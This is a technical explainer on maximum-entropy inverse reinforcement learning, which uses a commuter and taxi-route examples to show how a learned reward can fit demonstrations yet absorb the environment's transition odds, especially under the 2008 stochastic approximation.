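# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the entanglement of learned rewards with the environment

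## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL works backwards from the behaviour to the reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem to machine-learning researchers in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller.

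Maximum-entropy IRL, the most widely used family of methods, assumes that the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the observer records) usually picks good actions but not always the best one. The reward it returns often contains information about the demonstrator's environment. Such a reward can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong once the environment changes.

### The vocabulary of decision processes

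Most IRL research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, a commuter driving to the office each morning can go over a bridge or round a ring road. The ring road always takes twenty minutes. The bridge takes ten minutes when clear and forty when jammed, which happens one morning in ten.

A state s describes everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here the states are at home, on a clear bridge, on a jammed bridge, on the ring road, and at the office. An action a is something the agent can choose in a state; at home, the actions are "bridge" and "ring road". The dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Choosing the bridge leads to a clear bridge with probability 0.9 and a jammed one with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on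 earlier history.

The reward may depend on the state, written r(s), on the state and action, r(s,a), or on the next state as well, r(s,a,s'). Suppose the commuter loses one point for every ten minutes on the road, so that a clear bridge has reward -1, a jam -4 and the ring road -2, while home and office have reward 0. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9 (too steep a discount for so short a drive, but convenient for the arithmetic), the bridge is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × -1 + 0.1 × -4) = -1.17 on average and the ring road 0.9 × -2 = -1.8.

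A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A commuter who maximises expected discounted reward has the policy "always take the bridge". A trajectory is one run through the process, such as home, bridge, jam, office. Its probability is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the dynamics' probability for each outcome. The agent controls only the action probabilities.

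### An ill-posed problem, even with perfect data

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given a decision process without its reward and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of trajectories. Finite data make this harder but are not the main difficulty. If the demonstrator visits every state often enough, an observer can learn the policy and the dynamics as exactly as desired by counting how often each action and outcome occurs. Cao and colleagues therefore study the case where the observer knows everything except the reward, and even then more than one reward can explain the behaviour.

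The simplest reward that fits any demonstration is a constant. If every step gives a reward of c, then every policy has a discounted return of c/(1 - γ), and all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Cao and colleagues credit Russell (1998) with observing that the problem is ill-posed in this way. Another reward that always fits gives one point whenever the agent takes the demonstrator's action and nothing otherwise, so an agent that copies the demonstrator receives the maximum at every step. This reward only restates the policy and doesn't explain why the commuter prefers the bridge.

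Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit when the demonstrator is optimal and the reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π - P_a)(I - γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π is the table of state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent who takes action a everywhere. The term (I - γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under π. The inequality means that departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it never gives a higher long-run value than following it throughout. Each action and state contributes a linear constraint on R, and the rewards that satisfy all the constraints form a region. For the commuter, this region contains all rewards for which 0.9 times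 the reward of the clear bridge plus 0.1 times the reward of the jam is at least the reward of the ring road. A commuter who wants to save time can satisfy this condition, and so can one who is indifferent to delay but dislikes the ring road's scenery.

Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the candidate reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This gives the algorithm a single output, but the other candidates fit the data equally well.

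Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal in any environment. A more serious ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the observed environment but different behaviour optimal in another.

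### Why the reward and not a copy of the behaviour

Any reward in the region above would serve equally well for an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment. Such an observer can also do without a reward and use imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions without assuming that the demonstrator was trying to achieve anything.

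Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam from one morning in ten to six in ten. The bridge's value falls to 0.9 × (0.4 × -1 + 0.6 × -4) = -2.52, the ring road's stays at -1.8, and the commuter changes route. A copied policy still sends the car to the bridge. An observer who knows the true reward can put the new jam probability into the old calculation and find the right route without new demonstrations. Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell the general argument that even slight changes in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over.

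Economists had met this problem decades earlier. In the 1970s they fitted large statistical models to the past behaviour of consumers and firms, then used them to simulate new policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the fitted equations summarised decision rules, which people choose to suit their circumstances, and that a new policy changes those circumstances. One of his examples is an income-tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary. People who base their spending on their long-run income will barely cut their spending, so they immediately spend a larger share of their disposable income, and an equation fitted to earlier years predicts too large a fall in spending.

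Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. He argued that this success was no evidence that they could be used to evaluate policies, because the forecasts drew on a period in which policy rules had stayed roughly the same. Much the same argument applies to IRL, and Cao and colleagues cite Lucas for it. A learned reward that reproduces the demonstrations is like a model that forecasts well in the short term, and its good fit does not show that it will predict behaviour under other dynamics.

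The economists responded by estimating preferences and recomputing the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the branch of econometrics that does this for sequences of choices and show how closely it matches IRL. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past data offer almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the market under alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise the welfare of most Danes, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions. Rawat and Rust note that models that merely summarise behaviour can sometimes answer such questions too, but only where the policy has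 varied enough in the past.

The largest published machine-learning application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that IRL can run at scale, but weaker evidence that learned rewards transfer to a changed environment, because recommending better routes is easier than predicting what drivers will do after the roads change.

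The same reasoning explains the interest in IRL as a way for machines to learn human goals. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but people can demonstrate both. A machine that learns from these demonstrations will eventually have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it matters whether it learned what people wanted or only what they did in the kitchens it saw. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from people, includes IRL as one way to do this, but notes that IRL assumes people act to get what they want directly, which is often a poor way to communicate it. For example, asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches. The agenda also cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that what a person wants can't be inferred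 from their actions without assumptions about how rational they are, so every IRL method has to assume some model of how wants lead to actions.

### An agent that chooses with some randomness

The strict maximiser is an awkward model of a person. In a standard decision process there is almost always one best action per state, so a perfect optimiser never varies, and a single morning on the ring road would refute the model outright. The usual repair is to give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The size of the bonus is the entropy of the policy in the current state, H = -Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and reaches its maximum when all actions are equally likely. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward plus this entropy has a soft-optimal policy. Three equations describe it:

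Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))

Q(s,a) is the long-term value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state s'. The dynamics enter through this average. V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. The log-sum-exp in its formula is a softened maximum. It is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*). In the last equation, an action's probability grows exponentially with its advantage, A = Q - V.

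The second and third equations follow from the bonus. In each state the agent picks the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) minus a constant, which is V(s). The equations have exactly one solution, even though Q and V depend on each other. Kang shows that an algorithm can find it by starting from any guess and applying the equations repeatedly, with the largest possible error shrinking by the factor γ each time.

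Before the roadworks, the commuter's Q is -1.17 for the bridge and -1.8 for the ring road. The value of being at home is log(exp(-1.17) + exp(-1.8)) = -0.74, which is higher than either Q because of the entropy bonus. The commuter takes the bridge with probability exp(-1.17 + 0.74), or about 65%. With the roadworks, this probability drops to 33%.

A temperature λ multiplies the entropy bonus and so sets how random the agent is. The equations become V = λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) and π = exp((Q - V)/λ), and those above are the case λ = 1. Before the roadworks, the commuter takes the bridge on 99.8% of mornings at λ = 0.1 and on 52% at λ = 10. As λ approaches zero, the agent approaches a strict maximiser. Multiplying the temperature and all the rewards by the same number does not change the policy, so setting λ = 1 in effect chooses the unit of reward.

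Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the randomness as a way to model mistakes. Economists usually assume instead that the person always chooses the best option, given passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as a wish to stop at a particular bakery. Kang proves that if these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the two accounts yield the same equations and behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

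Randomness in the agent's choices helps the observer. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward would choose all actions equally often, so a 65/35 split rules out a constant reward and also shows how strongly the commuter prefers the bridge. But *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists the soft-optimal model among those under which the problem stays ill-posed. Some of the remaining alternatives are harmless, such as those produced by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') - Φ(s) to the reward for any function Φ of state. Others give wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the commuter's case, the split determines only the difference of 0.63 between the two Qs, while the rewards of the clear bridge, the jam and the ring road are all unknown. An observer could conclude that the ring road has reward -2 and that the bridge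 has reward -1.3 whether or not it is jammed. This fits the demonstrations exactly, because -1.3 is the average of -1 and -4 at the old odds of a jam. The reward is entangled with the environment because those odds are now built into it. When the roadworks begin, an observer using this reward would still predict that the commuter takes the bridge on 65% of mornings, but the actual figure is 33%.

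## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning turn demonstrations into a reward?

An observer watching the commuter needs a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) devised one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict the routes of taxi drivers, and most later work builds on it. Their method, MaxEnt IRL, gives each complete trajectory, or path, a probability that grows exponentially with the path's total reward. The observer then chooses the reward that makes the demonstrated paths most probable.

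The derivation is simplest when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The agent's choices alone then determine the path, as they do on a road map if one ignores traffic. Random dynamics require a correction because chance also affects the path. The 2008 method adds up rewards without discounting them, so γ = 1 throughout.

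### Matching feature counts

A city has hundreds of thousands of road segments, too many to learn a separate reward for each from a few thousand trips. Ziebart and colleagues therefore describe each state s by a short list of features φ(s), such as the miles of motorway it contains or whether it involves a left turn. Adding these up along a path τ gives the path's feature counts φ(τ), for example six miles of motorway and three left turns. The path's reward is θ·φ(τ), the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its weight in θ. If a motorway mile has weight -1 and a left turn -0.5, this path has a reward of -7.5.

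Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 why these counts are useful. If the demonstrator's true weights are θ*, the demonstrator's expected reward is the average of θ*·φ(τ) over paths, which equals the dot product of θ* and the average feature counts. Any policy with the same average counts therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever θ* is, so an observer can match the demonstrator's performance without finding out what the demonstrator wants. This guarantee assumes that the features include everything the demonstrator cares about, and it doesn't ensure that the estimated weights are accurate.

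Different behaviors can match the same feature counts. For example, an agent starts in S and can take action a to A, where the episode ends, or action b to B, which has two exits that each end the episode. The only feature is a visit to A, so the path through A has a count of 1 and the two paths through B have a count of 0. If the demonstrator reaches A on 60% of runs, matching the counts fixes the probability of the path through A at 0.6, but the other 0.4 can be divided between the two exits in any way.

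Ziebart and colleagues argued that earlier methods handled this freedom badly. Abbeel and Ng matched the counts by mixing several optimal policies, but gave no reason to prefer one mixture over another. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, searches for a single reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative, but it has difficulty when the demonstrations are imperfect and no such reward exists.

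### The distribution with the greatest entropy

Ziebart and colleagues broke the tie with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, -Σ P(τ) log P(τ), among all those consistent with the data. Its probabilities differ between paths only as far as the feature counts require. In the example, sending 20% of runs through each exit gives an entropy of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a split of 30% and 10% and 0.67 for using only one exit. The even split is the natural choice because the observer has no evidence about the exits.

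Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence, in which an observer must predict the paths while an opponent picks the true distribution from all those that match the counts. If the observer's penalty for each path that occurs is -log P(τ), predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximizes the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and returns a single reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but its formulas match the original ones on both points.

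Finding the distribution is an exercise in Lagrange multipliers. Let f be the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The observer maximises the entropy subject to two constraints: the expected counts must equal f, and the probabilities must add up to one. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the first and μ to the second, gives the function

L = -Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ)φ(τ) - f) + μ(Σ P(τ) - 1).

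At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

-log P(τ) - 1 + θ·φ(τ) + μ = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives exp(θ·φ(τ)) times a constant, which is the same for every path. Because the probabilities add up to one, this constant must be 1/Z:

P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(τ)), summing over all paths.

Z is the partition function. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as likely. The derivation does not assume that the agent behaves this way. It introduces the multipliers θ only to make the counts match, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that they are also the weights of the reward.

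Maximum entropy does not always resolve the ambiguity of IRL. It makes the path probabilities unique, since only one distribution has the greatest entropy, but it makes the reward weights unique only if the features vary independently of one another. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that it leads to unique reward parameters, which is true only under that condition. Suppose the observer in the example adds a second feature for visits to B. Every path visits exactly one of A and B, so a reward of 1 for A and a reward of -1 for B lead to identical probabilities, and the observer cannot use demonstrations to tell them apart.

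### Fitting the weights

The formula leaves θ to be found. Distributions of this form, in which the logarithm of the probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, make up what statisticians call an exponential family, and fitting them by maximum likelihood is routine. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f - log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z is Σ φ(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z, which is the expected feature count under the current weights. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

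f - Σ P(τ)φ(τ),

the observed counts minus the expected ones. If the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the model expects, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The gradient reaches zero when the counts match, so the maximum-likelihood weights give exactly the maximum-entropy distribution.

The second derivative of log Z is the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which is positive semidefinite, so minimising the negative log-likelihood is a convex problem. The log-likelihood therefore has no false peaks, and climbing it in small steps leads to the best fit from any starting point. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) use the same loss and gradient in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that convexity depends on the reward being linear in θ.

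In the three-path example, let θ be the reward for reaching A. Then Z = exp(θ) + 2, because the two paths through B have zero reward and contribute 1 each. At θ = 0 each path has probability 1/3, so the gradient is 0.60 - 0.33 = 0.27. A step of that size raises θ to 0.27 and the probability of A to 0.39, and the gradient falls to 0.21. The steps keep shrinking until exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 2) = 0.6, which means exp(θ) = 3 and θ = log 3 = 1.10. By then the average log-likelihood has risen from -1.10 to -0.95, which is the negative of the entropy of the 60/20/20 split.

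When the number of demonstrations is finite, the best fit may not have a finite weight. If all ten observed runs went to A, for example, the likelihood would keep improving as θ grew. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that has much the same effect as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They also note that the number of demonstrations needed to measure all the counts to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

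### Summing over paths without listing them

Both Z and the expected counts are sums over every possible path. Three choices at each of twenty junctions give about 3.5 billion paths. The 2008 algorithm avoids listing them by working through the states twice, first backwards from the end and then forwards from the start.

The backward pass computes a number Z(s) for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths that begin there. At a state where the episode ends, Z(s) = exp(r(s)). At any other state,

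Z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ Z(s'), summing over the actions,

where s' is the state to which each action leads. The probability of an action is its share of this sum, Z(s') divided by the total for all actions in s.

The forward pass uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent is expected to visit each state. It starts with one visit to the starting state and divides each state's visits among its successors in proportion to the action probabilities. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature counts for the gradient. The observer adjusts the weights and repeats both passes until these counts match those in the demonstrations.

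With θ = log 3, the backward pass in the example starts with Z = 3 at A and Z = 1 at each exit. B then has Z = 1 + 1 = 2, and S has Z = 3 + 2 = 5, which is the partition function for the whole problem. The agent takes action a with probability 3/5 and each exit from B with probability 1/2. Passing visits forward from S gives 0.6 visits to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to each exit, so the expected count is 0.6, as it should be.

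The logarithm of Z(s) is the soft-optimal value V(s), because taking logarithms turns the backward pass into the equation for V(s). The entropy bonus therefore gives B a value of log 2, or 0.69, even though its rewards are all zero. Gleave and Toyer prove that a soft-optimal agent in a deterministic environment produces exactly the MaxEnt distribution over paths. The agent picks each action with probability exp(r(s) + V(s') - V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every value except the first, which leaves exp(total reward - V(S)), or exp(total reward)/Z. With a discount factor below 1, the values no longer cancel exactly, and Gleave and Toyer restore the match by giving later choices less weight in the likelihood.

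Loops in a road network allow paths of any length, which can make Z infinite even if every step has a negative reward. Suppose every state has three possible next steps and each step has a reward of -1. There are 3^n paths of n steps, each with weight exp(-n), so together they contribute about 1.1^n to Z, which grows without limit as n increases. Ziebart and colleagues stop the recursion after a large fixed number of steps.

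Snoswell and colleagues later found that the published algorithm computes wrong visit counts in some stochastic environments, and wrote an exact one. The new algorithm also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, by padding the shorter ones with a dummy state until they are as long as the longest. This padding made it about ten times faster on a grid of 16 states and a hundred times faster on one of 64.

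### Whole paths and single steps

In two earlier probabilistic methods (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007; Neu and Szepesvári, 2007), the agent also chooses with some randomness, but the exponential applies to one action at a time. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the reward the agent would collect by taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

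In the three-path example with zero reward, both actions in S have Q* = 0, so under the per-action model the agent goes to A half the time and leaves by each of A's two exits a quarter of the time. Under MaxEnt IRL, each path has probability 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small road map of the same shape. They add that the per-action model's path probabilities change when the driver makes the return trip over the same roads, because the forks then come in a different order. Researchers in sequence labelling call this problem label bias. A path through many forks loses probability at each one and is never compared directly with paths that branched off earlier.

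As a result, the per-action model can make a better path less probable than a worse one. If each exit has a reward of 0.5 and A stays at zero, the agent in that model goes to A 38% of the time and uses each exit 31% of the time, so the least rewarding path is the most likely. MaxEnt IRL gives 23% for A and 38% for each exit.

The choice of model also changes the learned reward. Fitting a demonstrator who reaches A on 60% of runs takes a reward on A of log 1.5 = 0.41 under the per-action model and 1.10 under MaxEnt IRL. The gap is log 2, the value of having two exits from B. The bias comes from using Q*, which counts only the best continuation, regardless of how many others there are. It does not come from the step-by-step calculation itself, because the soft-optimal policy also assigns probabilities one action at a time.

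A drawback of counting continuations is that the inferred reward depends on how finely the observer maps the environment. If B had ten exits instead of two, the same 60% would imply a reward of log 15 = 2.71 on A. That is reasonable if the exits are real alternatives for the agent, but not if all ten lead into the same corridor. Economists know this problem from transport models with the same mathematical form, in which repainting half the buses a second colour lowers the predicted share of car drivers from a half to a third.

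Ziebart and colleagues also had a practical objection to the per-action models. Their later *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* points out that fitting these models is not a convex problem, so the search can stop at a reward that fits the demonstrations better than similar rewards do but is not the best fit overall.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they had collected over twelve weeks from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in and around Pittsburgh. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns and crossings as actions, and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. After discarding the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth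 of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

Twenty-two features described each route: the miles driven on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight on or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. Each trip's destination was a state with no further costs. The decision process therefore differed slightly between destinations, but the team assumed that drivers have the same preferences wherever they are going, so it used one set of weights for all trips.

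Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end points. One baseline chose the fastest route based on road speeds, and another was maximum margin planning. The per-action model served as two more baselines, one predicting its most likely route and the other predicting the route with the highest total learned reward.

| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability of the true route |
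|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Per-action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | -7.91 |
| Per-action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | -6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of its gain in shared distance over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, which the per-action model also did. Modeling whole paths instead of single actions added only about one percentage point. The advantage over the per-action model was larger in the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the route a driver actually took was typically nearly three times as probable under MaxEnt IRL.

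Path probabilities can also help predict a driver's destination partway through a trip. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each destination is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the Z for paths to it from the driver's current position and divided by the Z for paths to it from the start. A taxi heading west is therefore unlikely to be going to the east side of town, since few good routes there begin by heading west.

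*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, later added time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion to the model, using the same 25 drivers. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched to at least 90%. When models predicted the next turn directly from the destination, without any reward, their routes shared only about 62.5% of the distance, well below the fastest-route rule. This supports learning a reward over copying a policy, at least when trips have many destinations and there is little data on each. But all the test trips took place in the same city, so they did not test the reward on a changed road network.

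A later test on taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, raised doubts about the published algorithm, though not about the model. Snoswell and colleagues reduced a public set of 1.7 million trips by 442 taxis to 19,359 clean ones and trained on 70% of these. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always takes the shortest way. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule, with roughly a tenth as much distance in common with the true routes. A model with random weights also did far worse than the rule. The Pittsburgh figures may not have the same fault, because Ziebart and colleagues summed over only a limited set of reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded most of the circular paths.

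### Rewards from neural networks

A weighted sum of features can't express every preference. For example, a driver may like motorways only when they are empty, which a linear reward can express only if it has a separate feature for empty motorways. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward.

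The path formula and the two passes do not change. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of any one state is the number of times the demonstrators visited that state minus the expected number of visits under the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues use this difference as the network's error signal, and backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, computes how to change each weight. The linear method is the special case of a network with no hidden layers, and adding hidden layers makes the problem non-convex. Gleave and Toyer add that the original feature-matching justification does not hold for a nonlinear reward, but that the maximum-likelihood justification does and the method works well in practice.

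In one test world, each cell of a grid is randomly red or blue, and its reward depends on the colours of the nine cells in the three-by-three block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot represent this rule, because turning a given cell blue would always change the sum by the same amount. The network recovered the pattern accurately from demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random, but linear MaxEnt IRL did not. A rival method, which uses Gaussian processes to infer a state's reward from the rewards of similar states, needed more demonstrations than the network here but fewer on an older benchmark with a smoother reward.

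The passes over all states are practical for grids and road maps but not for a robot arm with continuous joint angles, so later methods estimate Z from sampled trajectories. When the states can be listed, researchers still use the 2008 likelihood and vary the form of the reward. Rusu and colleagues used a reward that decreases with the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. They fitted this model to the movements of visitors in a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. With 15 parameters, it predicted the visitors' paths better than a neural network with 1,601, though the test set contained only four visitors.

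## What goes wrong when the environment is random?

The formula P(τ) = exp(total reward)/Z holds only when the dynamics are deterministic. To cover random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the probability of each random outcome along the path:

P(τ) ∝ Π T(s'|s,a) × exp(total reward of τ).

This 2008 law describes an agent that can partly choose how random events turn out, although it looks like a natural extension. An observer who uses it fits the wrong likelihood, so the learned reward includes information about the dynamics even with unlimited data.

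### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which yields 0, and a risky one, which yields +2 or -2 with equal chance. The risky action is also worth 0 on average, so a soft-optimal agent takes it half the time.

The 2008 law gives the safe path a weight of exp(0) = 1, the winning path 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69 and the losing path 0.5 × exp(-2) = 0.07. The two risky paths have 3.76 of the total weight of 4.76, so the law predicts that the agent takes the risk 79% of the time. It also predicts a win on 78% of runs, although even an agent that always gambled would win only half the time.

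The error lies in how the law averages over outcomes. Without discounting, its backward pass amounts to

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')],

while a soft-optimal agent has

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')].

The first expression is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal only if every possible outcome has the same value. When these values differ only slightly, the gap is about half the variance of V(s'), so the agent in effect gets a bonus for taking risks under this law. In the gamble, the first expression gives the risky action a value of log 3.76 = 1.32 and the second gives 0.

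With a temperature λ, the law's average becomes λ log E[exp(V/λ)], a form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also gives. At λ = 0.1 the gamble is worth 1.93 under this formula, almost as much as a certain win, so the law predicts that the agent almost always takes the risk. At λ = 10 it predicts that the agent gambles 50.5% of the time. The soft-optimal agent gambles half the time at every temperature, so the law's error is largest at low temperatures, where demonstrators make few mistakes.

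The law gives almost no weight to large losses. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or take a shortcut that leads with equal chance to the goal or to a state worth -100. The shortcut is worth about 1 - log 2 = 0.31 under the law, because exp(-100) is practically zero. If the agent discounts the later arrival steeply enough, the law predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the shortcut's average reward is -49.5.

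The commuter's jams are a milder case. With no discounting and a jam on six mornings in ten, a soft-optimal commuter takes the bridge 31% of the time. Given the commuter's true rewards, the 2008 law predicts 54%.

### Where the law came from

Ziebart and colleagues presented the law as an approximation. Their starting point was to imagine drawing in advance the outcome of every action in every state. Given such a draw o, the environment is deterministic and the original formula applies, with its own partition function Z(o). The probability of a path is then

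P(τ) = Σ P(o) exp(total reward of τ) / Z(o),

summing over the draws that are compatible with the path. There are far too many draws to add up, so they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every draw. Z then comes out of the sum, and what remains is the product of transition probabilities times the exponential.

In the gamble, Z is 1 + exp(2) = 8.39 for a win and 1 + exp(-2) = 1.14 for a loss, so the assumption fails badly. If the stakes were +0.1 and -0.1, the two values would be 2.11 and 1.90, and the law would predict 50.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. The Pittsburgh taxi results don't depend on the approximation, because the road map was deterministic.

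Even the full sum wrongly describes an agent that knows the result of the draw before it chooses. It predicts that the agent gambles 88% of the time when the draw is a win and 12% when it is a loss. These average to the correct 50% only because the gamble is symmetrical; with a 90% chance of winning, the sum gives 80% when the correct figure is 83%. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) criticized the earlier approach for giving the agent this foreknowledge.

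Snoswell and colleagues later derived the 2008 law without approximation. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a path. Of all the distributions p that match the observed feature counts, the law minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)), a measure of how far p departs from q. The proof is sound, but it doesn't make the law a good model of an agent, because the minimisation can change the probabilities of chance events as well as those of the agent's actions. Gleave and Toyer describe the result as an agent that can make an outcome of probability T happen in exchange for a penalty of -log T. For example, the penalty for making a fair coin land the right way is only log 2, or about 0.69.

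### How the odds get into the learned reward

So far we have used the true rewards, and the law has overestimated the agent's willingness to take risks. Fitting the law to demonstrations produces a different error, because the demonstrations come from the real environment, where wins and losses occur at their natural rates.

The soft-optimal agent plays safe on 50% of runs, wins on 25% and loses on 25%. Suppose the observer gives each of the three outcomes its own reward and fits them by maximum likelihood. The law matches these frequencies only if

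exp(r_safe) : 0.5 exp(r_win) : 0.5 exp(r_loss) = 0.50 : 0.25 : 0.25,

which makes all three rewards equal. The fit is perfect, yet the learned reward treats winning and losing as equally good. Under the law, an agent that preferred winning would win more often than the odds allow, and no real agent does.

If the chance of winning rises to 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 2 - 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and the agent takes it 83% of the time. An observer using the learned reward still predicts 50%, with either the 2008 law or the soft-optimal equations.

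If the demonstrations had come from the environment with a 0.9 chance of winning, the fit would have given both risky outcomes a reward of 1.6 relative to the safe one. In a single choice of this kind, fitting the law always gives every outcome of an action the same reward, equal to the action's average reward under the old odds. The commuter's entangled reward has the same form, with -1.3 for the bridge whether or not it is jammed. Many other rewards also fit the commuter's behavior, but here maximizing the likelihood always produces a reward of this form.

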